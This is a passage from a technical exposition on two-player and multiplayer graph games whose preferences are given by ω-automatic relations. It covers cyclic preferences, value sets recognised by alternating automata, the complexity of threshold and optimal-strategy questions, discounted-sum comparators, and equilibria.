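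Now let Player 1 choose among three vertices with loops, one for each design, and count each design as at least as good as itself. Player 1 can meet every threshold because z is at least as good as x, x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. But whichever design Player 1 chooses, another available one is better, so there is no best guaranteed outcome. In a total preorder, this could happen only with infinitely many classes, but here it happens with three outcomes, all of them comparable.

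When preferences form a cycle, a player who can meet a threshold may also be unable to meet a lower one. Suppose the game consists of Player 2 choosing between x and z. Both are at least as good as x, so Player 1 meets the threshold x. The design y is worse than x, yet Player 1 cannot meet the threshold y, because Player 2 can choose z, which is worse than y. Each threshold still defines a win-or-lose game to which Martin's theorem applies, but binary search no longer works because the answer for one threshold implies nothing about the others.

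## Preferences given by automata, with no ordering assumed

Even when preferences are cyclic, each threshold play defines a game that one of the players wins. To determine which player wins, an algorithm needs a finite description of the preferences. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2025) uses a deterministic parity automaton that reads two plays x and y together, one vertex of each at a time, and accepts if Player 1 prefers y to x. Relations that an automaton can decide in this way are called *ω-automatic*. From here on, x ≼ y means only that the automaton accepts the pair (x, y). The relation need not be transitive or total, and x ≼ x may be false.

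The threshold is a play π from the start vertex. It needs a finite description too, so it has to be a lasso. Bruyère and colleagues ask whether Player 1 has a strategy such that π ≼ ρ for every play ρ consistent with that strategy.

### Comparing two plays in step

Suppose that in the running example Player 1 gives a, b and c the values 1, 2 and 3, and judges a play by the highest value that appears infinitely often. A one-state automaton can compare two plays x and y by this standard. When it reads a vertex of value p in x and a vertex of value q in y, it produces the larger of 2p − 1 and 2q as its priority.

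| | y at a | y at b | y at c |
|---|---|---|---|
| x at a | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x at b | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| x at c | 5 | 5 | 6 |

If P and Q are the highest recurring values in x and y, the largest recurring priority is the larger of 2P − 1 and 2Q. This number is even exactly when Q is at least P, so the automaton accepts exactly when y is at least as good as x.

This relation is a total preorder, but an automaton can also describe relations that are not. For the designer who compares outcomes by cost, performance and reliability, a combined automaton can run three automata in parallel, one for each criterion, and accept if at least two of them do. The resulting relation may contain cycles. Preferences can also depend on the past. For example, Player 1 may prefer target B to target C only if the token has already visited A, which the automaton can record in its state. When two plays share an opening,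 the automaton compares their continuations from the state it reached at the end of that opening. Player 1 therefore has at most as many different preference relations over continuations as the automaton has states, however long the opening is.

The automaton is separate from the arena, so a designer can change one without rebuilding the other. In games with many players, this separation can make the description of the game exponentially shorter than encoding every player's preferences in the arena.

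A designer who wants an ordering can test whether the relation is a preorder, meaning that it is reflexive and transitive. The test for reflexivity searches for a play x such that the automaton rejects the pair (x, x). The test for transitivity runs three copies of the automaton and searches for plays x, y and z with x ≼ y and y ≼ z but not x ≼ z. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin prove that checking whether a relation is a preorder is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve with memory logarithmic in the input length. The check can therefore be done in polynomial time.

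### The value as a set of plays

With a numerical payoff, a single number answers all threshold questions (apart from the borderline case when no optimal strategy exists). An arbitrary relation has no such number, so Bruyère and colleagues define the value of a vertex v as the set of all thresholds that Player 1 can meet:

Val₁(v) = {π : Player 1 has a strategy from v such that π ≼ ρ for every play ρ consistent with it}.

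For the mean payoff in the running example, this set would contain the plays whose average is at most 3/2. If Player 1 judges plays by the highest recurring value instead, Val₁(a) contains the plays in which c does not recur. Player 1 can make b recur by always moving from a to b, and Player 2 can keep c from recurring by always moving from b to a.

In this definition, Player 1 may use a different strategy for each threshold. An *optimal* strategy is a single strategy that meets every threshold in Val₁(v). Bruyère and colleagues compare three preferences on an arena where Player 1 starts at v₀ and can loop there or move to v₁ or v₂. Once the token reaches v₁ or v₂, Player 2 can keep it there.

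In the first example, v₁ and v₂ are both targets, and Player 1 wants to reach a target as quickly as possible. The automaton needs three states. It stays in the first while neither play has reached a target, moves to an accepting state if y arrives first or both arrive together, and moves to a rejecting state if x arrives first. The first state is also accepting, because two plays that never arrive are equally good. Let c* be the smallest number of moves within which Player 1 can force the token to a target, which is the rank of the start vertex in the attractor. The value is the set of plays that take at least c* moves to arrive or never arrive. The attractor strategy is optimal, so Player 1 should leave v₀ at once.

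The second example is the earlier preference for leaving as late as possible, where never leaving is the worst result. Player 1 can meet any threshold by waiting long enough, so Val₁(v₀) contains every play from v₀. However, no strategy is optimal. Leaving after k loops fails the threshold of leaving after k + 1 loops, and never leaving fails every threshold that reaches a target.

The third example uses the ordering by inclusion, with v₁ and v₂ as separate targets. As before, Player 1 can reach either target but cannot force a visit to both, so no strategy is optimal. Val₁(v₀) contains every play that does not visit both targets. The automaton uses 16 states, 9 of them accepting, to record which targets each play has visited.

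The value cannot always be defined as the best plays in this set, because there may be none. In the second example, every play in the set has a better one, so the list of best plays would be empty even though Player 1 can meet every threshold. The definition would work in the third example, where the best plays are those that visit exactly one target and every other play in the set is below one of them. With cyclic preferences, a list of best plays could also be misleading, because a player who can meet one threshold may be unable to meet a lower one.

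### An automaton for the value

The value can contain infinitely many plays, but a finite automaton can recognise it. Bruyère and colleagues build an *alternating* automaton that reads only the threshold π and accepts exactly when Player 1 can meet π. A nondeterministic automaton can choose between several next states, and it accepts if some series of choices succeeds. An alternating automaton can also split into several copies that continue from different states, and all the copies must succeed.

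Let A be the automaton for the preference relation. Apart from a start state, each state of the new automaton is a triple (t, u, q), where t is the current vertex of the threshold play, u is the current vertex of a play ρ in the game, and q is the current state of A.

1. Read the next vertex t′ of the threshold, and reject if the arena has no edge from t to t′.
2. Let A read the pair (t, u), which gives a priority and a new state q′.
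3. If u belongs to Player 1, choose one successor u′ of u and continue from (t′, u′, q′). If u belongs to Player 2, split into one copy for each successor.

The choices in step 3 form a strategy for Player 1, and the copies follow all plays consistent with it. All copies succeed exactly when π ≼ ρ for every such play ρ. A has to be deterministic because two copies with the same past must be in the same state of A, however their plays continue.

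If the arena has |V| vertices and A has |A| states, the new automaton has 1 + |V|² · |A| states and needs no more priorities than A. In the running example, this gives 10 states with the one-state automaton above and 28 with the three-state automaton for quickest reachability.

If π is a lasso, its next vertex is always known, so only the two players make choices and the result is an ordinary parity game. Each vertex of this game consists of a position on the lasso, a vertex of the arena and a state of A, so the game has |π| · |V| · |A| vertices, where |π| is the total number of vertices in the lasso's path and cycle.

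When the threshold in the running example alternates between a and b, and the values are again 1, 2 and 3, the lasso has two positions, so the parity game has six vertices. Their priorities are in the first two rows of the table. If Player 1 loops at a, the priorities alternate between 2 and 3, and Player 1 loses. If Player 1 always moves from a to b, the token is at b infinitely often, which gives priority 4, and the only higher priority that can occur is 6. Player 1 therefore meets the threshold.

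The threshold that starts at a and then alternates between b and c is too high. Player 2 can always send the token from b back to a. Priority 5 then occurs whenever the threshold play is at c, and priority 6 never occurs because the token never reaches c.

A positional strategy in the parity game gives a strategy in the original arena with at most |π| · |A| memory states, each recording a position on the lasso and a state of A. In the second example above, the required memory grows with the threshold because Player 1 has to count how often the threshold play loops. Le Roux and Pauly's method requires one bound on memory for all thresholds, so it does not apply to this example, even though the preference is a total preorder.

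### What the questions cost

Bruyère and colleagues settle the complexity of four of the following five questions and give bounds for the last.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can Player 1 meet a given threshold? | Parity-complete |
| Is there a threshold that Player 1 can meet? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a given finite-memory strategy meet a given threshold? | NL-complete |
| Is a given finite-memory strategy optimal? | PSPACE-complete |
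| Does Player 1 have an optimal strategy? | PSPACE-hard, in 2EXPTIME |

The product with the lasso reduces the first question to a parity game. Conversely, take any parity game and add a new start vertex for Player 1, with a loop and an edge to the old start vertex. The threshold is the play that stays on the loop forever. Let x ≼ y hold exactly when x is this threshold and y leaves the loop and then satisfies the parity objective. The threshold is not at least as good as itself under this relation, so Player 1 can meet it only by leaving the loop and winning the parity game.

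The algorithm of Lu and colleagues solves parity games in polynomial time, so the threshold problem is now in P for every ω-automatic preference, even with no assumptions about order, provided that the input includes the automaton. The automaton may be very large if it combines many criteria.

The second question is harder because the algorithm has to find a single threshold that works for every copy of the alternating automaton. It converts the alternating automaton into a nondeterministic one that tracks all the copies together. The nondeterministic automaton can have exponentially many states, but the algorithm generates them only as needed, so it needs only polynomial memory. The question is trivial for many ordinary preferences, because if some play from the start vertex is at most as good as all others, Player 1 can always meet the threshold set by that play.

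To prove PSPACE-hardness, Bruyère and colleagues start from the question of whether a nondeterministic Büchi automaton B accepts every infinite word. In their game, each relevant threshold encodes a word w. Player 1 can hand the token to Player 2, who then chooses an infinite sequence of states of B. The resulting play is better than the threshold unless the sequence is an accepting run of B on w. If B accepts w, Player 2 can choose such a run, so Player 1 cannot guarantee a better play. If B rejects w, Player 2 has no accepting run to choose, so Player 1 can guarantee one. Player 1 can therefore guarantee a play better than some threshold exactly when B rejects some word.

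The third question is the easiest because only Player 2 has choices left to make. The algorithm searches a graph for a play ρ that is consistent with the strategy but does not satisfy π ≼ ρ.

To check whether a strategy is optimal, the algorithm searches for a threshold π in Val₁(v) and a play ρ consistent with the strategy such that π ≼ ρ fails. The strategy is optimal if no such pair exists. The game built from B shows that checking optimality is also PSPACE-hard. Player 1 has another option at the start, which leads only to plays that are not better than any play. Choosing this option is optimal exactly when the value is empty, because then there is no threshold to meet.

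The last problem is to find a strategy that works without knowing the threshold. Player 1 must guarantee a play ρ with π ≼ ρ for every π in the value. The set of such plays is an omega-regular objective. The algorithm first builds a nondeterministic automaton that reads ρ and guesses a threshold in the value that ρ fails to meet, which can increase the size exponentially. Making the automaton deterministic for use in a game can increase the size exponentially again. If an optimal strategy exists, the method finds one with at most doubly exponential memory. As with temporal-logic objectives, a polynomial algorithm for parity games would speed up only the final step.

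Finding an optimal strategy is PSPACE-hard even without an opponent. Suppose Player 1 writes a finite word, and each of n thresholds has a finite automaton that accepts exactly the words meeting it. If each automaton accepts at least one word, Player 1 can meet each threshold separately, but an optimal strategy is a word that all n automata accept. Deciding whether such a word exists is PSPACE-complete.

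### What the opponent can guarantee

Player 2 has the opposite preferences, so Val₂(v) is the set of plays π for which Player 2 has a strategy that guarantees ρ ≼ π. Swapping the two plays in the automaton for ≼ gives an automaton for Player 2's preferences, so all the complexity results also hold for Player 2.

If the players use strategies that guarantee a play π₁ in Val₁(v) and a play π₂ in Val₂(v), respectively, the outcome ρ satisfies π₁ ≼ ρ and ρ ≼ π₂. If the relation is transitive, then π₁ ≼ π₂. This is a form of *weak duality*, which means that what one player can guarantee never exceeds the limit the other can enforce. Without transitivity, the two comparisons with ρ don't determine how π₁ and π₂ compare with each other.

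In the running example with the values 1, 2 and 3, Val₁(a) contains the plays whose highest recurring value is at most 2, and Val₂(a) contains those for which it is at least 2. Every play from a is in at least one of the sets, and the plays worth exactly 2 are in both. Determinacy ensures this coverage for total preorders but not for partial orders, because the play that Player 2 forces may be incomparable with the threshold.

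### Which payoffs an automaton can compare

Every omega-regular objective gives an ω-automatic preference. So do quickest and latest reachability, the limit superior of the weights, and the orders on several omega-regular goals that Bouyer and colleagues study. The comparison of discounted sums with discount factor λ is ω-automatic exactly when 1/λ is a whole number, according to Suguman Bansal's thesis, *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020).

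An automaton can compare the discounted sums of two plays by tracking the gap between them. At each move, it multiplies the gap by 1/λ and adds the difference between the two new weights. In the running example, the weights lie between −2 and 6, so this difference lies between −8 and 8. With λ = 1/2, all later differences together can offset a gap of at most 8, so the automaton can decide which play is better once the gap is above 8 or below −8. Until then, the gap is one of 17 whole numbers, which a finite automaton can store along with the last pair of vertices. If the gap stays in this range forever, the two sums are equal.

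With λ = 2/5, the automaton would have to multiply the gap by 5/2 at every move. The gaps would no longer be whole numbers, and their denominators could grow without limit. The same difficulty arises when Player 1 has to achieve a given discounted sum exactly, a problem that is also decidable when 1/λ is a whole number. The restriction excludes every discount factor above 1/2, including the factor of about 0.95 for an interest rate of 5 per cent.

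The framework does not cover mean payoffs, because finite memory is not enough to compare them. This limit goes back to Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi's *Comparator automata in quantitative verification* (2018), which studies automata that compare numerical payoffs. To see why, suppose that play x alternates between earning 1 for m moves and 0 for m moves, while play y earns 0 whenever x earns 1 and 1 whenever x earns 0. Both plays average 1/2, so an automaton for the mean payoff would have to accept the pair.

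If m is larger than the number of states, the automaton visits some state twice during each stretch in which x earns 1. We can lengthen each stretch by repeating the moves between the two visits. The automaton then goes through the same states again, so the same priorities recur and it still accepts. But x now earns 1 more often than y, so x has the higher average and the automaton should reject.

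A deterministic parity automaton cannot express a mean-payoff preference, even though a player needs only a positional strategy to guarantee the best mean payoff. Bruyère and colleagues suggest using pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack, and conjecture that these could express total-payoff and energy objectives.

### Several players

With several players, each has their own automaton. Nash equilibria are useful only if the preference relations are strict, because under a reflexive relation, keeping the same strategy would count as an improvement. An equilibrium may not exist even with one player, for example if that player always prefers to reach the target one move later. A play is the outcome of an equilibrium exactly when, for each player, the others can follow the play and prevent that player from gaining by leaving it. The alternating automaton for the value can check this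 if it also records whether a player has left the play. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is therefore PSPACE-complete, and remains so if the outcome must meet a threshold for each player or satisfy an LTL formula. The problem can be much harder outside this framework. Brice (2025) proves in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* that deciding whether some equilibrium gives each player a payoff in a specified range is undecidable for energy games and, for discounted sums, at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem.

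An equilibrium may rely on threats that a player would not want to carry out. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium rules this out by requiring that the strategies remain an equilibrium after every opening. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026), in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, study these equilibria when there are finitely many payoffs, each corresponding to an omega-regular set of plays. The players may rank the payoffs in any way, even in a cycle. Deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium meets given thresholds is complete for exponential time. This holds even with only two players, or with an unrestricted number of players who each have only three payoffs.

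In *rational synthesis*, one player, the leader, announces a strategy, and the other players respond with an equilibrium among themselves. If the leader only needs some equilibrium to meet a given threshold, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If every equilibrium has to meet it, Bruyère and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable, even with a single follower. The proof uses the infinite Post correspondence problem, which gives two dictionaries that translate letters into words and asks whether some infinite sequence of letters has the same translation in both. In the game, the leader writes a sequence of letters, and the follower can interrupt at any letter and demand the translation from there on by either dictionary. The follower's automaton compares only neighbouring translations, which takes little memory. If the leader has a solution and translates it correctly, these comparisons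 form an endless chain in which the follower always prefers another play, so there is no equilibrium. Any mistake breaks the chain and leaves the follower with a play that no other improves on. No play meets the leader's threshold, so the leader succeeds only if there is no equilibrium, which requires a solution to the correspondence problem. Checking a given finite-memory strategy of the leader is PSPACE-complete.
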